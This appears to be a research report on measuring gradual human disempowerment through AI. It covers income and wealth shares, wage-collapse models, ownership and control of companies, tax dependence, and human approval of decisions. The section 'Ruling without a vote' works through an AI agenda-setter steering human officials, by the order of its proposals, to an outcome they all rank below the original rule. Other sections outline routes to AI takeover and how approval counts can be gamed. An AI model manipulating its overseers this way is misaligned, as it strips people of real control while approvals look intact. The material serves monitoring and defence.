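| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| B | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| C | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 60% |

The labour share is the same in B and C, although people in C receive far less. The human share is the same in A and B, although people in B have lost half their income from work and, with it, much of their power to strike or quit.

If a government taxes a worker's wages to pay a pension, that money is already in the first column and must not be counted again as a transfer. If the government in C taxed 20 of the 40 retained elsewhere and paid it to people, the human share would rise from 60% to 80%. The monitor should report transfers separately because people would then depend on the state for a quarter of their income.

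According to DiSalvo and York's figures, employees and the self-employed receive 77.4% of net private income in the United States. Imputed rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, adds about five points. The rest is profits, interest and other rent, some of which reaches people and some of which stays in companies. By this rough estimate, the human share is at least 82%, so the United States is still much closer to A than to B or C.

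The human share can be high even when most people are ruined, because property is so unevenly spread. The bottom half of US households, ranked by wealth, owned 1.1% of the company shares and mutual funds that households held in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Suppose the poorer half of the invented population gets 1.1% of property income and a third of all income from work. They then receive 20.3 of every 100 in A, 10.7 in B and 10.3 in C. B is almost as bad for them as C, even though the human share differs by 30 points.

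If national income doubled during the move from A to B, the poorer half would have 21.3 in the old units, slightly more than before, even though their share would have fallen by nearly half. The monitor therefore needs to report the inflation-adjusted incomes of the median person and the bottom half alongside the human share.

These measures can also diverge in the other direction. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, while mean income fell 6% and income inequality decreased slightly. According to Barr, the labour share fell faster after the pandemic, so a falling labour share does not necessarily leave the typical family worse off over a few years.

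### When wages hold and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what could happen to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task that humans can. They divide work into tasks that differ in complexity. At any moment, machines can do the tasks below some level of complexity and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so a surplus of one kind does little to make up for a shortage of another.

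As machines take over more tasks, workers move to the remaining ones. Automation raises wages at first because the economy produces more and needs more of the work that only people can do. Later it lowers them because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Investment raises wages by adding machines, which makes human labour relatively scarcer. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates compared with how fast tasks are automated.

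The model has an exact tipping point. Write K for the capital stock, L for the supply of labour and Φ for the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than an equivalent unit of capital, as long as

K ÷ L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and 60.8% of tasks automated, so the right-hand side is 1.55 and labour is scarce. If the capital stock never grew, the two sides would be equal once machines could do 82% of tasks. The table below applies the model's formulas to these starting values, with capital held fixed.

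| Tasks automated | Labour share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 66% | 100 |
| 70% | 46% | 83 |
| 75% | 34% | 65 |
| 82% | 18% | 36 |

In one model, wages lose almost two-thirds of their value while people still do the 18% of tasks that no machine can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, also concludes that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

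In reality the capital stock grows, so Korinek and Suh calculate how fast automation must be to outpace that growth. They first assume that human tasks can be unlimited in complexity, so some always remain for people. With their parameter values, wages keep growing if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. Below 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Above 18%, wages collapse to a fixed level and the labour share falls towards zero.

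Those thresholds are generous because the same values imply a long-run savings rate of 56% of output, far more than most countries save. If people saved 25%, the collapse threshold in the model would fall from 18% a year to 2.5%. The result is a poor guide to how much automation a real economy can absorb, but it shows how much the threshold depends on investment.

If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse whatever people save. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

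- In "business as usual", the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.
- In the baseline AGI case, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- In the aggressive case, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
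- In the fourth case, a burst of automation causes a collapse, but many hard tasks remain. Capital catches up around year nine, and wages start to grow again.

Wage growth is therefore weak reassurance, since wages also rise in the early years of the baseline AGI case. A wage collapse would not prove the loss permanent either, although nine years is a long time to wait for a recovery. A monitor who takes the model seriously would track, alongside wages, the fraction of tasks that only people can do and how quickly it is shrinking.

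One of Korinek and Suh's extensions adds a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If that resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario, where automation is slow. Rising payments to owners of land or minerals would then be an early sign of trouble. Another extension lets workers differ in skill. A shrinking group of "superstars" may earn ever higher wages while automation devalues most people's work. The labour share might not fall in that case, so the median wage has to be reported with it.

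Society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and a law requiring human judges to decide benefit appeals would reserve such a job. With enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also benefit workers, but it means giving up a growing fraction of output.

In the model, the pace of automation does not depend on wages. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits a colleague with the objection that high wages are a reason to automate. If people keep a few well-paid tasks, companies will direct their research at those tasks. Labour's share could then fall even if there were no limit to the complexity of human work. This is a serious objection to the optimistic case, though it would apply less to jobs that the law reserves for people.

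### Tracking an AI share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that statisticians define an "AI share of GDP", separate from the labour share and the capital share. GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything a country produces. A separate AI share would be useful because the capital share combines income from data centres with income from flats and tractors, so it doesn't show which of them is growing.

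AI systems receive no pay, so somebody has to decide what their work is worth. Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with software that costs $2 a decision, where caseworkers would cost $40. The AI's work is worth $2 million at the price the agency pays, or $40 million at the cost of the human work it replaces. Neither figure is obviously wrong. At market prices, the AI share could fall even as the agency handed over more decisions, because the software got cheaper. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that this could happen across the economy, because computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce but ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it.

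Spending on AI equipment is an even worse substitute. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP.

An AI share would be most useful as three figures: revenue from AI services, the amount of work AI does, and the income that goes to the owners of AI systems. The owners' income is the most informative about power because it leads people to ask who the owners are.

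### Who owns, and who decides

Suppose a company runs an AI system that assesses claims for the benefits agency. Households own 40% of the company directly and 30% through a pension fund. A charitable foundation, the state and a holding company own 10% each. Households and the foundation each own half of the holding company.

One workable rule is to count wealth as human-owned if identifiable living people can sell it, spend it or demand payment from it. The pension fund's shares count because its members have a legal claim on them, even though they don't choose the investments. The foundation's shares don't count because nobody can demand a payment from it. The state's shares belong to citizens collectively, but no citizen can sell a portion of them, so they need a separate category. The holding company's shares have to be traced to its own owners. The result is 75% human-owned, 10% state-owned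 and 15% owned by the foundation.

The same rule works for a company that AI largely runs. The monitor doesn't treat the company as a final owner, but traces its shares to whoever holds them. If two such companies own each other and no person holds shares in either, tracing never reaches a human owner, and their wealth belongs in a separate category. Growth in that category would be a warning even if the law never allowed an AI system to own anything. A national monitor should also show foreign human owners separately, because a government that depends on them may have little reason to serve its own residents.

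People can own most of a company without controlling it. In the same invented company, suppose that households holding 15% of the shares vote and those holding the other 25% don't. The foundation and the state, with 10% each, vote as their human boards decide. The pension fund and the holding company, with 40% between them, vote as their software recommends. Shareholders vote only 75% of the shares, so software determines 53% of the votes cast (40 out of 75). Living people own three-quarters of the company, but the smallest group that can settle a vote consists of the pension fund and the holding company, which both follow software.

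Human control of a company can also rest with very few people. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a founder owns ten that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The company is under human control, but the founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined, by 100 votes to 90. A monitor should therefore record who receives the income from the shares, who or what decides the votes, and how many people it would take to replace the directors.

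Control also affects how to interpret economy C, where 40 of every 100 is retained elsewhere. If living people own the companies that retain it, their shares should gain value, and they could vote to have the profits paid out. If they can't force a payout, they own the money only nominally.

### How household wealth is spread

The official US figures describe wealth that belongs to households. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports the Federal Reserve's estimates for the second quarter of 2026:

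| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household wealth |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% |

The top 1%'s share of household wealth is the highest since the series began in 1989, and the top 0.1% of households alone hold 15% of the total. In the central bank's separate survey, summarised by EconoTimes, the median household had $215,000 in wealth, and the threshold for the top 1% was $16.3 million.

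Company shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The top 1% own about 51% of household shares and funds. If AI raised company profits, and companies paid the gains to households in proportion to those holdings, about $51 of every $100 would go to the top 1% and $1.10 to the bottom half. This is the main reason to doubt that share ownership, as currently distributed, could replace wages for most people.

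The bottom half's wealth can grow even when its share of the total is small. It had $4.28 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, about 7% more than a year earlier before inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). The inequality also predates AI. The bottom half held 3.5% of household wealth in 1989 and 4.1% in 1992, but its share fell below 1% after the housing crash because most of its wealth was in mortgaged homes. Using the years just after the crash as a baseline would therefore show a large recovery.

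The quarterly estimates also have a weakness as an early warning. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed has data on total household wealth each quarter but surveys households only every three years. It estimates the distribution between surveys and projects it forward after the latest one. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out before the results of the 2025 survey, so they are probably projected from the 2022 survey. If AI profits were changing the distribution of wealth, the quarterly series might not fully show it until the next survey. The two sources also differ on the richest tenth's share of wealth, which is 68.9% in the quarterly estimates and nearly three-quarters in the survey. Either can serve as an indicator, but switching between them would create a false change of several percentage points.

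How long people could manage without their next payment also matters for the argument from dependence. In another Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 31% of respondents in 2025 did not have the cash to cover an emergency expense of $500 or more. Someone in that position can't easily quit a job, join a strike or wait six months for a tribunal. The fraction of people who could live on their savings for three months would be a useful supplement to the wealth shares, and it could rise even while the top 1% pulled further ahead.

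### How far a state still needs people's work

The share of public revenue that comes from work measures how much financial reason a government has to keep people healthy, educated and employed. A narrow version counts payroll contributions and income tax on wages. A broader version adds the sales taxes workers pay when they spend their wages.

Suppose the three economies above tax income from work at 30% and all other income at 20%.

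| Economy | Tax on work | Tax on people's property income | Tax on retained income | Total | Share from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 69% |
| B | 9 | 12 | 2 | 23 | 39% |
| C | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 39% |

The move from A to B leaves the human share of income at 90%, but it lowers work's share of state revenue from 69% to 39% and total revenue from 26 to 23. The government might then raise taxes on property or spend less on benefits. People still provide 91% of revenue in B, as workers or owners, but only 65% in C, where the rest comes from income that never reaches them. Reporting both work's share and people's share of revenue would show whether a state has shifted its reliance from workers to owners or away from people altogether.

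A government can also change the figure by changing its tax rates. If A cut its tax on work from 30% to 20%, the share from work would fall to 60%, although people worked and earned as much as before. The government could reverse the cut whenever it needed the money, so it would still have largely the same interest in having people employed. A second calculation, with tax rates held at their baseline, would separate this effect from a real decline in income from work.

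Another useful indicator is the smallest number of taxpayers whose loss would cut a government's revenue by a tenth. If millions of workers provide that tenth, each has little influence, but the government has reason to keep them working. If three AI companies provide it and could move abroad, the government may start to serve the companies instead. This number could change quickly in an economy like C, where about a third of all tax comes from retained income.

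Evidence from oil states and Colombian towns suggests that the source of a government's revenue sometimes affects how well it treats people, but a state needs more than revenue. A government funded entirely by AI profits could still depend on human police, nurses and benefits officials. So the monitor should also count the essential public services that would stop if their human staff went on strike. If the benefits agency could keep paying and refusing claims while all its caseworkers were on strike, the state no longer needs them for that work, however much of its revenue still comes from wages.

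## Counting the decisions that need a human's approval

An institution that no longer needs its staff's labour may still have rules that require staff to approve its decisions. The nominal approval share is the fraction of consequential decisions that a human must formally approve. Two monitors can get very different shares for the same agency if they list its decisions differently.

### Where the law draws the line

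Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

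Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an official really decides and software only helps. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Member states dropped the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Three-way talks between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording stays in force in the meantime.

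The EU AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including judging eligibility for public benefits, ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. A listed system is exempt if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work, but systems that profile people are always high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The Act rarely requires a person to approve each result, although two people must normally confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. A later amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as judging eligibility for benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported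 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines its terms in the most detail. It covers decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It applies when software "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. A decision can therefore still be covered when a human signs off on it. But the law doesn't require a human to approve decisions beforehand. After an adverse outcome, the person affected can ask for review by someone who has authority to override the decision, considers the underlying evidence and doesn't default to the software's output. The organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially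 reasonable".

The law replaces a broader 2024 act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Law | Decisions it covers | If a human makes the final decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Not covered, if the human really decides | In force, with changes under negotiation |
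| EU AI Act | Those in listed high-risk uses | Still covered | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Those in seven fields, if software materially influences them | Still covered | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

A monitor can't adopt any of these definitions unchanged. A list that followed Article 22 exactly would contain only decisions without real human involvement, so the nominal approval share would be close to zero by definition. Colorado's law leaves out content moderation and many activities related to fraud prevention. A list based on it might therefore miss a seller whose marketplace listings disappear or a claimant whose payments stop because software suspects fraud.

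It makes more sense to borrow Article 22's test of how seriously a decision affects someone, ignore the word "solely", and use the other two laws as checklists. The count also has to include decisions that humans make without AI. Suppose staff decide 800,000 claims themselves and software decides 200,000 alone. The nominal approval share is 80%, but a monitor who counted only the decisions involving AI would report zero.

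Some serious decisions never appear in an agency's records. If a claim sits unanswered past the legal deadline, the claimant gets no money and has no refusal to appeal. The monitor should count that claim as a refusal that nobody approved.

### Building the fraction

Suppose 900,000 of the benefits agency's 1,000,000 decisions a year are awards and 100,000 are refusals. Its software makes all the awards and refuses 40,000 claims for missing documents without human approval. An official must approve the other 60,000 refusals.

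By simple count, the nominal approval share is 6%, which makes the agency look almost fully automated even though officials approve most of its refusals. Weighting each decision by what a mistake would cost the claimant raises the share, because refusals then count for more. If a wrong refusal costs someone $1,000 a month and a typical error in an award costs $50, each refusal should count 20 times as much as an award.

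| Decision | Number a year | Must a human approve it? | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award | 900,000 | No | 1 | 900,000 |
| Refusal for missing documents | 40,000 | No | 20 | 800,000 |
| Other refusal | 60,000 | Yes | 20 | 1,200,000 |

The weighted share is 1,200,000 ÷ 2,900,000, or 41%. Without weights, the agency could improve its figure by moving officials to easier work. If they stopped approving refusals and approved 120,000 awards instead, the simple share would double to 12%, while the weighted share would fall to 4%.

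The weights are a matter of judgement. With a weight of 5 for refusals, the original share would be 21%, and with a weight of 50 it would be 51%. Losing $1,000 also does more damage to someone without savings. The monitor should set the weights before seeing the results. It should also publish the share for refusals alone, here 60%, which needs no weights as long as refusals have similar stakes.

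A decision counts toward the numerator only if it can't take effect until a person agrees. This excludes decisions that are spot-checked after a payment has stopped and those reviewed on request, as in Colorado. It also excludes refusals that go out automatically unless an official objects within 48 hours. If an official approves 500 refusals with one click, all 500 count, however little attention each one gets.

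The monitor should take a random sample of decisions and check that a human approved each one before it took effect. The agency's rulebook isn't enough to show that decisions need a human's approval in practice, since the software may not enforce it.

### How splitting and relabelling change the result

Suppose the agency starts recording five steps for each of the 60,000 refusals that officials approve: checking identity, reading the income record, classifying the household, calculating the entitlement and issuing the refusal. If officials still approve only the last step, the share falls, although nothing has changed for claimants. The share rises if officials instead approve the first four steps and the software issues the refusal, even though no human then approves any refusal.

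The agency could also change the count by relabeling decisions. It could call the 40,000 refusals for missing documents "closed files" and leave them off the list, or call them "recommendations" and have a clerk confirm each one.

| What the agency does | All decisions | Weighted | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 6% | 41% | 60% |
| Splits refusals into five steps; officials approve the last | 5% | 16% | 18% |
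| Splits refusals into five steps; officials approve the first four | 19% | 62% | 71% |
| Calls refusals for missing documents "closed files" | 6% | 57% | 100% |
| Calls them "recommendations" that a clerk confirms | 10% | 69% | 100% |

Splitting a decision can also avoid an approval threshold. If an official must approve any cut above $100 a month, software could make four cuts of $50 and take $200 a month from a claimant without anyone's approval. To catch this, the monitor can treat all changes to one person's entitlement within, say, three months as a single decision. That decision counts as approved only if a human had to agree to the step or steps that caused the loss. The monitor can also track the number of recorded decisions per claimant. A sudden jump or drop in that number, without a change in caseload, suggests that somebody has changed what counts as a decision.

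This rule deals with splitting and closed files, but not with the clerk. The clerk's approval counts because it is formally required, and only a separate test can show whether it prevents mistakes.

Advice is hard to classify because software can determine a result without recommending anything. Colorado's law exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But if an AI summary leaves out a doctor's letter, an honest official may refuse a claim that the letter would have supported. The monitor should record whether approvers work from the original file or only from a summary.

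*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models an AI adviser that can only send messages. The paper measures a person's loss as the difference between what they could originally have achieved without the adviser and what they can expect to achieve with it. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring its advice, even though their goals stay the same.

The model compares people with their original abilities, and a monitor should do the same. Suppose caseworkers once decided 90 of 100 test cases correctly without software, and now decide 80 correctly with it. If they would now also decide only 80 correctly without it, comparing their aided and unaided performance today would show no loss.

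### Counts from real systems

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending an email) by AI agents that customers had built on Claude, the company's AI model. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

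The 73% figure is not a nominal approval share, because a human can be involved "in some way" without having to approve the action, and most tool calls aren't consequential decisions. Claude did the classifying. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude's labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for involvement as upper bounds. The figures may also miss some involvement, because Anthropic can't see whether its customers have people review the results later.

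Counting tool calls also gives more weight to long tasks. Suppose one agent edits a file 200 times while a programmer watches, and another stops a claimant's benefit with no human involved. The count would show human involvement in 99.5% of actions. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, so the results are a poor guide to benefits or insurance. They also cover only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

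About 8,000 tool calls were irreversible actions and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, so every irreversible action could have happened without a human. A monitor should judge reversibility by what happens to the person, because a benefits agency can reverse a refusal in its database after the claimant has lost a home.

The same study suggests that people may approve fewer actions and still keep control. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people need to be able to step in when it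 matters.

Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for programming. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise. An official who lets a wrong refusal through gets no such feedback. The evidence from programmers is therefore a weak reason to remove approval from benefit decisions, though it is a better reason not to treat every fall in the share as harm.

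Results also depend on whether a monitor counts plans or actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The equivalent in a benefits agency would be ministers setting the eligibility rules while software decides how they apply to each household. Most claimants would care about the software's decisions at least as much as the ministers'.

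A company might instead count how much of its work AI leads. Suppose AI systems lead a quarter of its research projects, up from almost none six months earlier. That figure doesn't show how many results a person had to approve. An institution could truthfully report both that AI leads most of its work and that humans approve all of it. If the share rose that fast, a monitor who counted once a year could learn of the change many months late.

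Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms already send a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict someone's content. Each published statement names the platform and indicates whether the decision was automated (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). A separate field records whether the content was detected automatically (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026). This distinction is useful because software may find a post that a human then decides to remove.

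Benefits agencies could publish something similar, but they should avoid the database's weaknesses. Platforms fill in the automation field themselves, and their answer doesn't show what any human involved did. The database also has to exclude personal data, so outsiders can't group the decisions that affect one person, and such grouping is the main defence against splitting. An agency could give each claimant a random code, let an independent auditor do the grouping, and publish only the totals.

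### Who can settle a decision

Committees make many consequential decisions, and a single approval box can't show how power works within a group. The model by Moon and Boudreaux, from the US research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. It tracks decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

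In these terms, a decision needs a human's approval if every decisive coalition contains at least one human.

Suppose a five-member committee at the benefits agency decides by majority who gets emergency payments. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
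|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The important change comes with the third AI member. Until then, the humans can decide without the AIs, but the AIs need at least one human's vote. Afterwards, the three AIs can decide without any human, and the two remaining humans need an AI's vote. The committee's nominal approval share therefore drops from 100% to zero. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so a monitor who tracked only their size would miss the change.

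Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. It can matter well before AIs take the third seat. Suppose the two AIs on a mixed committee are copies of one model and always vote together. If each of the three humans is equally likely to vote yes or no, the humans are unanimous in only two of the eight possible combinations of their votes. In the other six, the AIs decide the result, even though every majority includes a human and the nominal approval share is still 100%. Three AIs from different developers might disagree as often as people do, and the humans would then keep much of their influence.

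RAND suggests that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in any group that can decide a high-stakes matter. On the committee with three AIs, 16 of the 32 possible groups of members (including the empty one) can settle a case. Requiring at least one human to agree would reduce this only to 15, and the AIs would need just one willing human. Requiring both humans to agree would leave seven. Each human would have a veto, but the committee would deadlock more easily, and the humans still couldn't approve a payment without an AI's vote.

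Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, studied this kind of trade-off in human organisations and warned that members' power under the rules doesn't predict how they will behave.

Human disenfranchisement, another of the model's routes, means that fewer people take part in decisions, and it can happen even if no AI has a vote. If software prepares the cases so well that the agency cuts the committee from five officials to three, any two can settle a case. If the agency later keeps only one official, the smallest decisive coalition has one member. The nominal approval share stays at 100% throughout, but the size of the minimal coalitions reveals the change. As these coalitions shrink, fewer people would have to be careless, biased or under pressure for a bad decision to go through.

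### Ruling without a vote

The model's remaining route is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that human decision-makers see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three routes because people don't know about the options the AI leaves out. For example, an official with a doubtful claim might see buttons to refuse it or refer it to the fraud team, but no button to phone the claimant.

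Agenda control can work even when every option gets its turn. Suppose five human officials are choosing how the agency should contact people before it refuses them. The current rule is to phone everyone. An AI system with no vote proposes one alternative at a time, and whichever option wins becomes the rule to beat in the next vote. The AI's instructions are to cut costs, so it ranks text messages first, then letters, then phoning only families with children, and phoning everyone last. The officials rank the options like this:

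| Officials | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Letter | Phone families only | Phone everyone | Text message |
| Two | Phone everyone | Text message | Letter | Phone families only |
| One | Phone families only | Phone everyone | Text message | Letter |

The AI first proposes phoning only families, which beats phoning everyone three votes to two. It then proposes a letter, which wins four to one. Finally it proposes a text message, which wins three to two, and the voting ends.

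All five officials would rather phone everyone than send text messages, but the AI never put those two options to a vote against each other. Humans cast every vote and approved every change, and all ten minimal coalitions were entirely human, so neither the nominal approval share nor a count of coalitions by votes would show a problem.

Officials who looked ahead would be safe from this if the AI had to publish its three proposals in a fixed order. Three of the five would see that accepting the letter leads to text messages, and the committee would stop at phoning families. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that an agenda setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result can get its favourite outcome, even when voters look ahead. This requires enough rounds and, for every policy except the setter's favourite, another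 policy that both the setter and a majority prefer.

The officials' preferences fit that pattern. With three votes to come, they can work out that rejecting the AI's first proposal would eventually lead to letters. Three of them prefer text messages to letters, so they accept the proposal and end up with text messages anyway.

The result assumes that everyone's preferences are known. This is rarely true of a real committee, although an AI system with access to past votes and emails might guess them well. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) used evidence from human committees to conclude that controlling the agenda can by itself be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they did not know how wide the range of circumstances was.

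In the example, the problem would be fixed if any official could call a final vote between the winning option and the original rule, because phoning everyone would then win by five to nothing. A monitor should therefore record who can add an option, who can call another vote, and how many of a committee's adopted options came from a human. A list of the options that the software evaluated but left out would also help, provided that a person checks whether the list is complete.

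### The end state

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nothing can pass without all its members, and nobody else's agreement is needed. This coalition could be a single human rather than a group of AI systems, such as a dictator or, at least for matters that shareholders decide, a founder who can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The monitor therefore has to report who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

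Boudreaux expects an AI-controlled end state to be hard to leave, partly because the AI systems would have to give power back. This prediction is about behaviour and doesn't follow from the mathematics. A parliament could still replace an agency's software, for example, if it had kept the staff needed to run the agency without that software.

If AI systems filled all five seats on the committee but decided independently, there would still be ten minimal coalitions, so the committee wouldn't have reached the end state. But five copies of one model that always agree are effectively one decision-maker, so a monitor should count them as a single member.

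The same caution applies across an agency. Suppose separate departments decide eligibility, investigate fraud, set budget priorities and hear first appeals. Formally, each has its own staff and its own decisive coalitions. If all four let the same model make their decisions, that model is the smallest decisive coalition in each, and a claimant who appeals one department's decision to another is asking the same model to decide again.

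## Testing whether human approval changes anything

Suppose the benefits agency required an official to sign every refusal. The nominal approval share for refusals would be 100%, however little attention each file got. To learn whether the signatures protect claimants, a monitor has to multiply that share by the catch rate, the fraction of wrong decisions that officials stop when they review them. If officials stopped 60 of every 100 wrong refusals, the effective approval share would be 60%. If the agency required signatures on only 60% of refusals and officials still stopped 60% of the wrong ones they reviewed, it would be 36%.

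### Why people approve what they haven't checked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. A caseworker whose screen opens with "Refuse: income too high" is prone to both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to approval requests because they keep getting them.

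Avola is a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. According to its entry in an official algorithm register, it decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how that safeguard could fail. Caseworkers may rely on the tool too much because they believe that one which simply "implements the law" can't have the biases of systems that learn from data. This scenario comes from a risk analysis, and the paper doesn't document a case of it, but it is plausible for any agency whose software applies written rules.

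Workload can make checking impossible even for people who want to do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

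Reviewers also lose skills they no longer use. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when needed. An official who hasn't calculated an entitlement by hand for three years may read a file carefully and still miss a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on AI comes partly from programmers' own accounts and from a study of essay writers, so it doesn't show how quickly benefits officials would lose their skills.

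Finally, reviewers may see the mistake and sign anyway. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes examples. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

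A reviewer's attention can also depend on what the software recommends. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers who use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the software only supported their decisions. In one case study, managers were trained to review every candidate's score, but they concentrated on candidates the tool marked green and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person submitted them. The same habit would be especially harmful in a benefits agency, because the applicants the software recommends refusing are the ones who need a second look.

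### What happens when professionals work with AI

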